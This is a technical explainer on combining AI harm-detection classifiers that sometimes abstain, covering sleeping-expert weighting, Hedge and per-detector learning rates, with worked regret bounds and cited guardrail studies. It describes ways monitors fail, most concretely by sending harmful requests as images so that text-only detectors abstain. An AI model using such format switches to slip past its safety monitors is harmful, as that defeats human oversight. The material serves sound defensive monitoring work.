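# Combining harm classifiers that abstain when threats change: sleeping-expert weighting and fixed-share

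## What does it mean to combine harm detectors that abstain?

A harm classifier is a program that reads an item, such as a question to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply, and returns a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the item is harmful. Companies run these classifiers on the inputs and outputs of their AI models to block dangerous requests and answers. They often use several. One may cover harm in general, while another covers only fraud or only biological weapons. A narrow classifier abstains on items outside its subject, meaning it gives no score. The operator then needs a rule for combining the available scores into one, and a way to revise that rule as evidence accumulates about which classifiers are reliable.

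Online learning, the branch of machine learning that processes items one at a time and adjusts after each, offers two families of rules for combining classifiers. Sleeping-expert weighting handles abstentions, and fixed-share adapts when the best classifier changes. Both extend an older rule, Hedge, which assumes that every classifier scores every item.

Call such a classifier a *detector*, *awake* on the items it scores and *asleep* on the rest, and call the rule that combines the scores the *aggregator*. (The theory's own word for a detector is "expert", or "specialist" if it sometimes sleeps.)

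### Why a detector abstains

The obvious reason for a detector to abstain is an input's subject, but format and language can also be reasons. The moderation model that OpenAI offers to developers takes text and images but no audio, and seven of its thirteen harm categories, including harassment and hate, apply to text only. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the new model is more accurate than the previous one, "especially in non-English languages", so an operator still running an older detector might reasonably have it abstain on languages it handles badly.

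A detector can also abstain because it is unsure. For *AEGIS*, a content-moderation system from the chip maker Nvidia, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) gave their annotators a category called "Needs Caution" for ambiguous items. They trained one version of a detector to count those items as unsafe and another to count them as safe. Abstaining would have been a third option. Detectors can also abstain because of cost. The AEGIS detectors are themselves large language models, and Ghosh and colleagues call it "not feasible" to run all of them on every item indefinitely, so some will not be run on some items.

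### One round

The theory treats each item as one round of a repeated game. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) describes the game for forecasters of electricity demand, some of them specialised in winter or public holidays. The game fits harm detection once a blocking decision is added, as follows.

1. An item arrives.
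2. At least one detector is awake on it, and each awake detector gives a score.
3. The aggregator gives a weighted average of those scores.
4. The system compares this combined score with a threshold, then blocks the item or allows it.
5. A label, harmful or harmless, may follow, for instance from a human reviewer.
6. Once the label is known, the aggregator and every awake detector take a *loss*, a penalty for the score each one gave.

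A common penalty is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label. If the item is harmful, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a score of 0 gives an infinite loss.

The loss is calculated from the score, but the user sees only the decision in step 4. A rule can therefore have a low total loss and still be paired with a badly chosen threshold. OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, and the same caution applies to any combined score.

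Suppose a system has four detectors and receives 100,000 items. The general detector is always awake. The code-attack and fraud detectors are each awake on 5% of the items, or 5,000, and the biology detector is awake on 0.2%, or 200. If no two of these narrow detectors are awake on the same item, the general detector is the only one awake on 89,800 items, and one narrow detector is also awake on each of the other 10,200.

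### Simple rules that go wrong

Abstention is easy to misread as "safe". For example, when OpenAI's moderation endpoint receives an image without text, it returns a score of 0 in every text-only category. That 0 looks the same as a confident finding of no harm, so developers can only distinguish the two by checking a separate field that lists which input types each score covers.

Suppose a dangerous biology question reaches the four-detector system. The biology detector gives it 0.95 and the general detector gives it 0.30. The average is 0.625, above the blocking threshold of 0.5, so the system blocks the question. If the two sleeping detectors are counted as zeros, the average falls to 0.31 and the question goes through. Those zeros contain no information about the question, yet they override the high score from the detector designed for it.

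Majority votes have the same weakness. *Safe responses matter* (2026) describes a guardrail that releases a text if more than half of its classifiers vote "safe". The rule is coherent because all of them vote. If the four-detector system used this rule and counted sleepers as "safe", the biology question would pass by three votes to one. If only the awake detectors counted, the vote would be one to one and the question would not pass, since a tie is not a majority.

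When a detector doesn't block an input, that can be no evidence that the input is safe. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent two text-only detectors requests drawn as images, with a fixed placeholder sentence in the text channel. Neither detector blocked any of the 300 inputs, of which 100 were harmful, 100 were harmless but chosen to look suspicious, and 100 were ordinary. The output was the same whatever the image contained, so it carried no information about harm.

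Blocking whenever any awake detector fires avoids this problem but raises more false alarms. If four detectors each independently flag 2% of harmless items, at least one fires on 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, of harmless items. The variants of one recent guardrail, *PGuard* (2026), have false alarm rates above 2%, intercepting on average 3.69 to 5.05% of harmless text queries and 2.32 to 2.80% of harmless responses.

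Abstention keeps the overall false-alarm rate below the sum of the detectors' individual rates. In the four-detector system, most items are judged only by the general detector, and the overall rate is about 2.2%. The rate is just under 4% for items that a narrow detector also judges. The extra false alarms therefore affect people with legitimate business in the sensitive subjects, such as security engineers and biology students.

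Real detectors are rarely independent, so combining them tends to add fewer false alarms than independence implies, but also to catch fewer additional harmful requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set seven detectors to flag 1% of harmless prompts each. Pairs that blocked a prompt if either detector fired flagged 1.5 to 1.9% of harmless prompts, below the 1.99% that independence implies. Their misses also overlapped. The test set included 344 harmful requests that a chatbot refuses when the wording is blunt but answers when it is soft. The best single detector missed 153 of these, and the best pair missed 108, but at a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. The best single detector with its threshold loosened to that same rate missed 116, so most of the pair's apparent benefit came from flagging more prompts.

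Combining more components can cause many more refusals of harmless prompts than their individual results suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around one model and sent it 100 harmless prompts. The worst single safeguard led to 39 refusals. Tested separately, the seven refused 60 distinct prompts in total, fewer than the 81 expected if their refusals were independent, but the full stack refused 83. Two of the safeguards alter what the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Detectors that only give scores don't alter the input, so the 60 is the better guide for them.

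A fixed average over only the awake detectors avoids both of these faults, but it ignores past performance, so a detector that has been wrong for a month counts as much as one that has been right. When Karne averaged the rankings of two detectors instead of using the either-fires rule, the average beat the best single detector for one pair out of 21. Averaging hurt every pair that included Llama Guard 3, the weakest of the seven detectors on the soft requests. Pairing it with the strongest detector raised the number of requests missed from 153 to 305.

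### Hedge: weights that depend on past loss

Hedge addresses the missing memory. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, developed it for the general problem of dividing resources among a set of options, and textbooks such as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also call it exponential weights. Assume for the moment that no detector ever sleeps. Every detector starts with weight 1, and in each round the aggregator averages the scores in proportion to the weights. When the label arrives, each weight shrinks:

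new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly one round's loss changes a detector's weight. Say two detectors with equal weights give a harmful item 0.9 and 0.3, under log loss with η = 1. The combined score is 0.6. After the label, the first weight has shrunk by a factor of 0.9 and the second by a factor of 0.3, so the first detector now holds three quarters of the total. (Some versions pick one detector at random, with chances proportional to the weights, instead of averaging. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) presents Hedge that way, and AEGIS applies it that way to harm detectors.)

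The measure of success is *regret*, the aggregator's total loss minus that of a chosen comparator. For Hedge, the comparator is the single detector with the lowest total loss over the whole run, so it can be identified only after the run ends.

Under log loss with η = 1, the bound on regret takes only a few lines.

- The update multiplies a detector's weight by the probability that the detector gave to the true label. (This is Bayes' rule.)
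- The aggregator's own probability for the true label is the weighted average of those probabilities, which equals the total weight after the update divided by the total weight before it.
- Multiply these ratios over all rounds and everything cancels except the final total weight divided by the starting total, N, the number of detectors.
- The final total is at least the final weight of the best detector, and that weight is e^(−its total loss).

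Taking logarithms shows that the aggregator's total loss is at most the best detector's total loss plus ln N. With four detectors, the extra loss is at most 1.39 over all 100,000 items combined, the same as the loss from giving the true label a probability of 0.25 once. Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, state this guarantee and add that the mixture never does better than the best detector.

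Other penalties cost more. For losses between 0 and 1 that are convex (so that the loss of an average score is no more than the average of the losses), regret after T rounds is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term comes from starting without knowing which detector is best, and it falls as η rises. The second comes from reacting to each round's noise, and it grows with η. The two terms are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), which makes the bound √((T/2) ln N), the form given in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022). With four detectors and 100,000 items, η is about 0.0105 and the regret is at most 263. No other rule can have worst-case regret that grows more slowly with T and N, according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018).

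The bounds hold for every sequence of items, including one written by an adversary. They only compare the aggregator with the detectors, so if all four detectors are poor, an aggregator with zero regret is as poor as the best of them. A regret of 263 is only 0.0026 per item overall, but the biology detector has just 200 items. The total loss on those items cannot exceed 200, so the bound would still hold if the aggregator got every one of them wrong.

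Hedge also can't handle abstentions directly. If we record a sleeping (abstaining) detector's score as 0 under log loss, the first fraud attempt that arrives while the biology detector sleeps gives that detector an infinite loss and permanently sets its weight to zero. Under a bounded loss, the error is mostly in the other direction, because the biology detector gets credit for thousands of harmless items it never examined. Sleeping-expert weighting leaves a detector's weight unchanged while it sleeps.

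### What can change

Hedge's performance is also measured against a single detector for the whole run, which may be the wrong comparison when the run is long. Koolen and de Rooij note that the best expert may change because the process behind the data evolves or because the experts themselves do. For harm detectors, it is useful to divide these causes more finely because they call for different remedies.

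*Mix shift* is a change in how often known kinds of item occur, while each detector stays as accurate as before on each kind. For example, tax season might raise the share of fraud-related items from 5% to 15%. Fraud then counts for more in each detector's total loss, so a different detector may have the lowest total.

*Detector drift* is a change in a detector's accuracy on a kind of item it already scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the AI model they protect. They set each probe's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of about 1%, then replaced the model with an updated release. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but its scores had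 shifted. That shift would directly change the output of an aggregator that averages scores, because it uses the scores themselves rather than their ranking.

A *new threat* is a kind of harm that no available detector recognises well. The softly worded requests come close to this. Karne's seven detectors together still missed 184 of the 344 when their combined false-alarm rate was held at 1%. Reweighting helps little here because a weighted average can never exceed the highest score that goes into it. If every awake detector scores an item below 0.2, any weighted average of those scores is also below 0.2.

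Attackers can also react to the detectors. One of the text-only detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested blocked all 100 harmful requests when they came as text, and none when the same words came as an image. Switching formats took no disguise or special skill. In an operator's logs, the switch might look like an ordinary change in the mix of requests, such as a week with more images than usual. But the sender chose the format because it made a detector abstain, and can choose another after the next block.

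## How does sleeping-expert weighting work?

The idea of predictors that can abstain came from a program that filled in a calendar. In *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, Blum (1997) predicted the location, length, start time and weekday of a professor's meetings. He built one small predictor for every pair of facts that had occurred together, such as "the event is a meeting" and "the attendee is a graduate student". Each predictor was awake only when both facts held, and then gave the most common answer from the last five such occasions. Blum called these predictors specialists and combined the awake ones by a weighted vote. The vote got the location right for 75% of 1,685 meetings, compared with 64% for the decision-tree system then in use. In a run with more features, 59,731 specialists existed by the last meeting, but at most 561 voted on any one meeting.

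Blum's theoretical bound assumed that some specialists never make a mistake, and that at least one of these is awake for every item. In the same year, Freund, Schapire and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. Their motivating case was sorting news articles by subject, with specialists that each wake when a particular word appears, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 words. A harm detector that wakes only for biology questions is also a specialist in this sense.

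### The rule

Every detector starts with the same weight, 1/N, so the weights sum to 1. Each round then has four steps.

1. Average the scores of the awake detectors in proportion to their weights.
2. When the label arrives, multiply the weight of each awake detector by e^(−η × loss), as Hedge does.
3. Multiply all the awake weights by one common factor that brings their total back to what it was before step 2.
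4. Leave the weights of the sleeping detectors alone.

Without step 3, a detector would lose weight just for being awake. Suppose the general detector is the only one awake for 20 items in a row, and gives the true label a probability of 0.9 each time. Under log loss with η = 1, step 2 multiplies its weight by 0.9 twenty times, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.03. The fraud detector has been asleep throughout, so its weight is still 0.25. On the next fraud item, it would have about eight times the general detector's weight, even though there is no evidence that it is better. When only one detector is awake, step 3 restores exactly the weight that step 2 removed.

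### Four rounds

This example uses the four-detector system from before, with log loss, η = 1 and all weights at 0.25. The first item is a request for computer code. The general detector gives it 0.3 and the code-attack detector gives it 0.9, so the combined score is 0.6. The item turns out to be harmful. Step 2 multiplies the two detectors' weights by 0.3 and 0.9, which gives 0.075 and 0.225. Their total falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so step 3 divides both by 0.6 to restore the total. The general detector ends the round with 0.125 and the code-attack detector with 0.375, while the two sleeping detectors stay at 0.25.

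Three more rounds, each with a different set of detectors awake, give the following weights. (When an item is harmless, the probability that a detector gave to the true label is one minus its score.)

| Round | Scores of the awake detectors | Combined score | Label | General | Code | Fraud | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | general 0.3, code 0.9 | 0.60 | harmful | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
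| 2 | general 0.1, fraud 0.4 | 0.30 | harmless | 0.161 | 0.375 | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| 3 | general 0.2 | 0.20 | harmless | 0.161 | 0.375 | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| 4 | general 0.3, biology 0.95 | 0.70 | harmful | 0.069 | 0.375 | 0.214 | 0.341 |

Round 3 leaves the weights unchanged, because a weight can only change relative to the other awake weights and only the general detector was awake. In the running example, the general detector is the only one awake on 89,800 of the 100,000 items, so labels on those items don't affect the weights. All the evidence about which detector to trust comes from the other 10,200 items.

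The code-attack detector's column shows a drawback of the rule. Its share of the weight that it splits with the general detector on code items rose from 75% after round 1 to 84% after round 4, although it didn't score anything in between. The share rose because the general detector lost weight by doing badly on a biology question. The rule keeps a single weight for each detector across all subjects, so a general detector that is poor on biology but excellent on code loses influence on code items after each biology failure and has to win it back.

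An operator who minds this can enter the general detector several times, as separate copies that are awake for different subjects. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, use a similar construction, which they credit to Tosh and Hsu, to keep a predictor accurate on many overlapping groups at once. Each of their experts pairs one predictor with one group and is awake only on items from that group. In the four-detector system, the general detector would become four copies, for code, fraud, biology and everything else. This would bring the total to seven detectors, and the disadvantage of adding three is small.

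### Why the regret is at most ln N

The guarantee under log loss follows from the update in a few lines. As with Hedge, step 2 multiplies the total weight of the detectors in play, here the awake ones, by the aggregator's own probability for the true label. To bring the total back, step 3 has to divide by that probability. Steps 2 and 3 together therefore come to

new weight = old weight × (detector's probability for the true label) / (aggregator's probability for the true label)

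for a detector that is awake, while the weight of a sleeping one doesn't change.

Now follow one detector through the whole run. It starts at 1/N and picks up one such ratio for every round on which it is awake. The logarithm of each ratio is the aggregator's log loss on that round minus the detector's. Added up, these logarithms are the awake-round regret, the aggregator's total loss minus the detector's over the rounds when that detector was awake. So

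final weight = (1/N) × e^(awake-round regret)

The weights are never negative, and the rescaling keeps their sum at 1, so no weight can exceed 1. Therefore e^(awake-round regret) is at most N, so the awake-round regret is at most ln N.

We can check this against the table. In round 1, the code-attack detector's loss was 0.11 and the aggregator's was 0.51, a difference of 0.41 when calculated from the unrounded losses. The detector's weight rose from 0.25 to 0.375, a factor of 1.5, and ln 1.5 is also 0.41.

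With four detectors, the bound is 1.39, and it holds for every detector at once after any number of rounds. On the biology detector's 200 items, the aggregator's log loss can therefore exceed the detector's by at most 0.007 per item on average. The bound is useful even for a subject that makes up 0.2% of the traffic, whereas the Hedge bound of 263 for bounded losses would hold even if the aggregator got all 200 items wrong.

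The aggregator can't trail all four detectors by close to the limit of 1.39 at once. Since the final weights sum to 1, the average of e^(awake-round regret) over the detectors is exactly 1. If the aggregator trails one detector by nearly 1.39, it must therefore be well ahead of the others on the rounds when they are awake. After the four rounds above, it trails the code-attack detector by 0.41 and the biology detector by 0.31, and it leads the fraud detector by 0.15 and the general detector by 1.28.

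Freund and colleagues proved a broader theorem that also allows the comparator to be a fixed mixture of detectors. They track the distance between the aggregator's weights and the mixture's, and show that it shrinks whenever the aggregator does worse than the mixture. When the comparator is a single detector, the proof reduces to the argument just given.

Starting weights need not be equal. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) shows that when they differ, the ln N in the bound becomes minus the natural logarithm of the detector's starting weight. If an operator starts the general detector at 0.7 and each narrow one at 0.1, the bound is 0.36 against the general detector and 2.30 against each of the others. With equal weights, the bound grows slowly as detectors are added, from 1.39 with four to 1.95 with the seven in the copied version and 6.9 with a thousand.

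The proof holds regardless of why a detector is awake or asleep, because in the game that Freund and colleagues define, an adversary chooses which detectors are awake, what scores they give and what the label is. An operator can therefore put a detector to sleep for any reason, such as a server timeout, as long as the average and the update use the same set of awake detectors. Suppose a reviewer sees that the fraud detector got an item wrong, decides that the item wasn't about fraud, and leaves the detector out of the update. The detector's score has already gone into the average, so the ratio in the update has the wrong denominator and the bound fails.

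If no detector is awake, the aggregator can give any score without affecting the regret guarantee, because the round doesn't count towards any detector's regret. A live system still has to block the item or let it through, so it needs a default decision unless a general detector is awake on every item.

Under log loss, as under Hedge, an awake detector that gives a harmful item a score of exactly 0 permanently loses all its weight. If every awake detector gives that score, the update divides 0 by 0. An operator can prevent both problems by limiting scores to between, say, 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the loss on any one item at 6.9. A long run of bad scores can still leave a detector with so little weight that it needs a long run of good ones to recover. Fixed-share addresses this problem through weight sharing.

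### A sleeper as a copy of the aggregator

The same rule can be described as running ordinary Hedge on all the detectors, with the aggregator's own score filled in for each one that is asleep.

In round 1 the awake detectors give 0.3 and 0.9, which average to 0.6, so the sleeping fraud and biology detectors are also assigned 0.6. The average over all four is still 0.6. When the item proves harmful, Hedge multiplies the four weights by 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Dividing by their new total, 0.6, gives 0.125, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.25, as before. The awake detectors alone determine the score assigned to the sleeping ones, so the calculation is not circular.

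Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2026), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, call this the "abstention trick" and trace it to earlier work on sleeping experts. They needed it because Bernstein Online Aggregation, the rule they wanted to use for temperature forecasts, assumes that every forecast is always available. Once the gaps are filled, such a rule runs without modification and keeps its guarantee. On a round when a detector sleeps, its filled-in loss equals the aggregator's loss, so only the rounds when it is awake contribute to the regret against it.

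An abstention should therefore count as the combined score of the awake detectors, because that is the only value that leaves their average unchanged.

Chernov and Vovk write the update in a form that makes the comparison explicit:

new weight = old weight × e^(η × (aggregator's loss − detector's loss))

An awake detector gains weight in a round if its loss is lower than the aggregator's, and loses weight if its loss is higher. A sleeping detector takes the aggregator's loss as its own, so its weight stays the same. A detector can also be right without gaining weight. For example, if the only two awake detectors both give a harmful item a score of 0.9, the combined score is also 0.9 and neither detector's weight changes.

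Blum's earlier rule had a cruder version of the same feature, raising a correct specialist's weight only when the combined vote was wrong. When Blum changed the rule to reward correct specialists every time, accuracy fell. He concluded that the weights shouldn't be read as a record of how often each specialist is right. The same warning applies to detector weights on a dashboard. In the table above, the general detector ends with the lowest weight of the four, partly because it was awake for every item and so had the most opportunities to do worse than the average.

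Filling in scores also suggests a way to handle a detector that only partly applies to a message. Pfitzner and colleagues point out that sleeping is a special case of a framework in which each expert reports a confidence between 0 (asleep) and 1 (fully awake). A detector for English text could then count partially when a message is half in English and half in Tagalog, whereas the basic rule requires it to be either asleep or awake. Pfitzner and colleagues use only 0 and 1.

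### Losses other than log loss

The bound of ln N comes out so cleanly because, under log loss with η = 1, the factor by which step 2 shrinks the awake total is exactly the aggregator's probability for the true label. Other losses lack this property. What survives for all of them is a bound on the *mix loss*, which is the loss that corresponds to the shrinkage of the awake total:

mix loss = −(1/η) × ln(weighted average of e^(−η × loss) over the awake detectors)

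By the same argument as before, the total mix loss over the rounds when a detector is awake exceeds that detector's total loss on those rounds by at most (ln N)/η. We still need to bound how much the aggregator's actual loss can exceed the mix loss.

For some losses it need not be worse at all. Chernov and Vovk treat losses that are *η-mixable*, meaning that for any scores and weights there is a single score whose loss is no greater than the mix loss, whichever label arrives. The awake-round regret is then at most (ln N)/η. Log loss has this property at η = 1, where the weighted average is the score required. Square loss, the squared difference between the score and the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), has it at η = 2, so for four detectors the bound is 0.69, again however long the run. (The two figures are in different units, so the smaller one isn't the better guarantee.)

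Under square loss, the weighted average is no longer always the right score. Suppose two awake detectors hold 90% and 10% of the awake weight and give an item scores of 0 and 1. The average is 0.1, and if the item is harmful the loss is 0.81, above the mix loss of 0.753. Any score from about 0.133 to 0.212 keeps the loss within the mix loss for either label. The formula for the score is slightly odd, but a detector can recover from a completely wrong score, because square loss multiplies its weight by e^(−2), or 0.135, before rescaling, where log loss would multiply it by zero.

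An operator may care about a loss that isn't mixable, such as the plain distance between the score and the label. Freund and colleagues handled that case and square loss with a separate analysis for each. Devaine and colleagues later gave one proof for every convex loss with values between 0 and L. It uses the weighted average as the score and relies on Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, to show that the aggregator's loss exceeds the mix loss by at most ηL²/8 per round. After T rounds the awake-round regret against any detector is then at most

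(ln N)/η + ηL²T/8

With η = √(8 ln N / (L²T)), this bound becomes L√((T/2) ln N). For losses between 0 and 1, the learning rate and the bound (about 263 in the running example) are the same as those for Hedge with every detector scoring every item, so abstentions don't loosen the worst-case bound.

For these losses, the two descriptions of the rule give different weights. In round 1, with the distance as the loss and η = 1, the general detector's loss is 0.7, the code-attack detector's is 0.1 and the aggregator's is 0.4. The four-step rule gives weights of 0.177 and 0.323, which sum to 0.5, as the rule requires. The update that uses the aggregator's loss as the benchmark gives 0.185 and 0.337, which sum to 0.523. The ratio between the two awake detectors' weights is the same in both versions, but in the second they gain a little weight relative to the sleeping detectors. The gap is much smaller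 at a realistic learning rate, though it can build up over many rounds. When Devaine and colleagues ran both versions on electricity forecasts, the weights were very different but the accuracy was often similar. Their worst-case bound for the benchmark version, when tuned, is twice as large as the four-step rule's, or about 527 in the running example, so the four-step rule is preferable if the guarantee is what matters.

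A bound of 263 is uninformative for a detector that is awake on 200 items, since the total difference in loss can't exceed 200. The proof gives a slightly tighter bound, because the term ηL²/8 arises only on rounds when that detector is awake. For the biology detector, those terms total 0.26, while (ln N)/η is 132. The bound therefore still allows the aggregator to do worse than the biology detector by an average of 0.66 per item, out of a maximum of 1. Almost all of that comes from using a learning rate suited to 100,000 rounds for a detector that sees 200. Rules that set the rate separately for each detector achieve bounds that scale with the time it spends awake.

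## What does the sleeping-expert guarantee compare against?

The guarantee compares the aggregator with each detector separately, over the items on which that detector is awake. The general detector is awake on all 100,000 items and the biology detector on only 200. Under log loss, the aggregator's excess loss is at most 1.39, which is tight enough for both comparisons. For bounded losses, such as the distance between score and label, the limit is 263, which is useless for the biology detector. A limit of order √(T_j ln N), where T_j is the number of rounds on which detector j is awake, would be about 17 for the biology detector before constant factors, or 0.08 per item.

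### A learning rate for each detector

According to Sun and colleagues, Blum and Mansour obtained a bound of this kind in 2007 by giving each detector its own learning rate η_j. The weight of a detector that scores only 200 items has to change quickly, while the weight of one that scores 100,000 can change slowly.

The proof is easiest to follow in a later variant by Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), from *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*. Each awake detector's share of the average is proportional to η_j times its weight, and the update is

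new weight = old weight × (1 + η_j × (aggregator's loss − detector's loss))

Take the distance as the loss, so that the aggregator's loss is exactly the weighted average of the awake detectors' losses.

- The gains and losses of weight then cancel, so the weights still sum to 1 and no weight can exceed 1.
- For x of at least −1/2, ln(1 + x) is at least x − x². With η_j no larger than 1/2, the logarithm of a detector's final weight is therefore at least −ln N + η_j × (awake-round regret) − η_j² × V_j. Here V_j is the sum of the squared differences between the aggregator's loss and the detector's, over the detector's awake rounds.
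- That logarithm is at most 0, so the awake-round regret is at most (ln N)/η_j + η_j V_j.

Since V_j can't exceed T_j, setting η_j = √(ln N / T_j) gives a limit of 2√(T_j ln N). For the biology detector, this limit is 33, or 0.17 per item.

These rates also affect the combined score from the first item. The biology detector's rate is 0.083 and the general detector's is 0.0037, so with equal weights the biology detector's score counts for 96% of the combined score on items they both score. If the biology detector gives an item 0.95 and the general detector gives it 0.30, the combined score is 0.92 instead of 0.625.

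This head start does harm if the specialist is bad. Suppose the biology detector's loss is 0.65 higher than the general detector's on each of the 200 items. Counting only the updates on those items, the biology detector would still have about 86% of the weight in the prediction at the end, and the aggregator's total loss on them would be about 120 higher than the general detector's. This is within the guarantee, which allows the aggregator to lose up to 745 more than the general detector over 100,000 items. An operator who wants protection in both directions can use the copies described earlier. A copy of the general detector that is active only on biology items has the same 200 rounds as the specialist, and so the same rate.

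### When nobody knows how often a detector will wake

The rates above depend on T_j, which an operator rarely knows in advance. Tosh and Hsu, whose method for groups builds on Blum and Mansour's rule, used half of their data to estimate how often each group occurs. Gaillard and colleagues' rule, Adapt-ML-Prod, instead lowers each rate as evidence accumulates, setting η_j to √(ln N / (1 + V_j so far)), capped at 1/2. This weakens the guarantee by an extra factor that grows like ln ln T, which is almost constant.

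AdaNormalHedge, which Luo and Schapire (2015) introduced in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, has no learning rate. For each detector, it tracks R, the regret so far over the rounds when the detector was awake, and C, the sum of the absolute differences between the aggregator's loss and the detector's. The weight grows roughly as e^(R²/3C) when R is positive. When R is −1 or lower, the weight is zero, but the detector can regain weight because the rule still updates R whenever the detector is awake. The rule also doesn't need to know the number of detectors, which suits an operator who adds them as new harms appear. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) applies it to sleeping experts that include one for every combination of start time and group.

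All these bounds assume losses between 0 and 1 and hold for any sequence of items. Their constants matter at the scale of the running example, so the table gives the largest awake-round regret that each rule's bound allows with four detectors and 100,000 items. The shared-rate column uses the tighter form of the four-step rule's bound, which includes the noise term only on awake rounds.

| Detector | Awake rounds | One shared rate | Own rate, T_j known | Adapt-ML-Prod | AdaNormalHedge |
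|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100,000 | 263 | 745 | 1,754 | 1,269 |
| Code or fraud | 5,000 | 138 | 167 | 402 | 284 |
| Biology | 200 | 132 | 33 | 91 | 57 |

Only the biology detector gains from the newer rules. AdaNormalHedge has a better limit than the shared rate for detectors awake on fewer than about 1,100 items, and a worse one for the rest. Sun and colleagues also analyse an adaptive version of Blum and Mansour's rule, but their limit for the biology detector is 130, barely below the 132 of the much simpler rule. Worst-case limits are also a poor guide to which rule will do better in practice. When Devaine and colleagues compared Blum and Mansour's rule with a simpler one with a single rate, the two performed equally well, so they kept the simpler one.

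### When the regret is much smaller

Gaillard and colleagues' bound is called second-order because it depends on the squared differences summed in V_j, which can be far below T_j. Suppose the fraud detector's loss differs from the aggregator's by 0.1 on each of its 5,000 items. The squared differences then sum to 50, and the Adapt-ML-Prod limit falls from 402 to 52. AdaNormalHedge's limit depends on the absolute differences, which sum to 500, so it falls only to 90.

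The second-order bound also weakens less than most when detectors abstain. Many ordinary rules have bounds that shrink when a detector's total loss is small. But adapting such a rule to sleeping detectors means assigning each detector the aggregator's own loss whenever it sleeps. The biology detector's total loss would then include the aggregator's losses on 99,800 items that the detector never scored, and the bound would go back to growing with √T. The second-order bound avoids this because the squared difference between the two losses is zero on those rounds, so they add nothing to V_j.

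Gaillard and colleagues' worst-case bound also helps with detectors that report a confidence between 0 and 1. If a detector halves its confidence on every item, each item contributes half as much to the regret against that detector. The bound's main term also halves, while the main term of Blum and Mansour's bound falls only to 71% of its former value.

If one detector is reliably the best, the regret can almost stop growing. Gaillard and colleagues assume that no detector sleeps, that losses are independent from round to round, and that the best detector's expected loss is at least α lower than any other's. Each unit of weight on the other detectors then adds at least α to the expected regret, and the squared difference in a round is at most the weight on those detectors. So the expected value of V is at most the expected regret divided by α. A bound of the form regret ≤ c√V then gives an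 expected regret of at most c²/α, which doesn't depend on the length of the run, apart from the almost constant ln ln T.

Sun and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to sleeping experts. They assume items are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and they compare a single combined predictor with the best available predictor on each of many overlapping groups. Their key assumption is a *Bernstein condition*, which requires that, for every possible weighting of the experts, the expected squared difference in loss on the group is at most γ times the expected difference. When the condition holds, the bound on average excess loss for the group falls in proportion to 1/n_g, where n_g is the expected number of items from the group. Without it, the bound falls only as 1/√n_g. A hundred times more biology items would cut the bound roughly a hundredfold in the first case and tenfold in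 the second. The same algorithm achieves both rates, so nobody needs to know in advance which case applies.

The condition holds with γ = 1 if some predictor makes no mistakes on the group. It also holds if no item is too ambiguous and the best possible classifier is among the candidates. For instance, if every biology item has at least a 90% chance of having its more likely label, γ is 1.25.

An average advantage over the whole group is not enough to improve on the slow rate. If the groups include languages as well as subjects, the best biology predictor would have to beat each rival by a margin on biology items in English, on those in Tagalog, and on every other such overlap. Sun and colleagues construct cases in which each group's best predictor has a clear advantage overall but not within every overlap, and prove that no learner can improve on the slow rate in those cases.

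These results are informative only for large groups. At 95% confidence and with γ = 1, one term of the bound on the biology detector's excess loss is already 2.08 per item, although the actual excess loss can't exceed 1.

### The best fixed ranking

An operator might prefer to compare the aggregator with a priority list, such as "use the biology detector if it is awake, then code, then fraud, and otherwise the general detector". Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma proposed this comparator. It keeps one ranking of all the detectors for the whole run and, in each round, follows the highest-ranked detector that is awake. *Ranking regret* is the aggregator's total loss minus that of the best such ranking in hindsight. Unlike awake-round regret, it gives one figure for the whole system.

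A ranking gives a score whenever some detector is awake, so ordinary Hedge can treat each ranking as an expert that never sleeps. Four detectors have 24 rankings, so under log loss the regret is at most ln 24, or 3.18. With 20 detectors the bound is only 42.3, but there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, too many to keep a weight for each.

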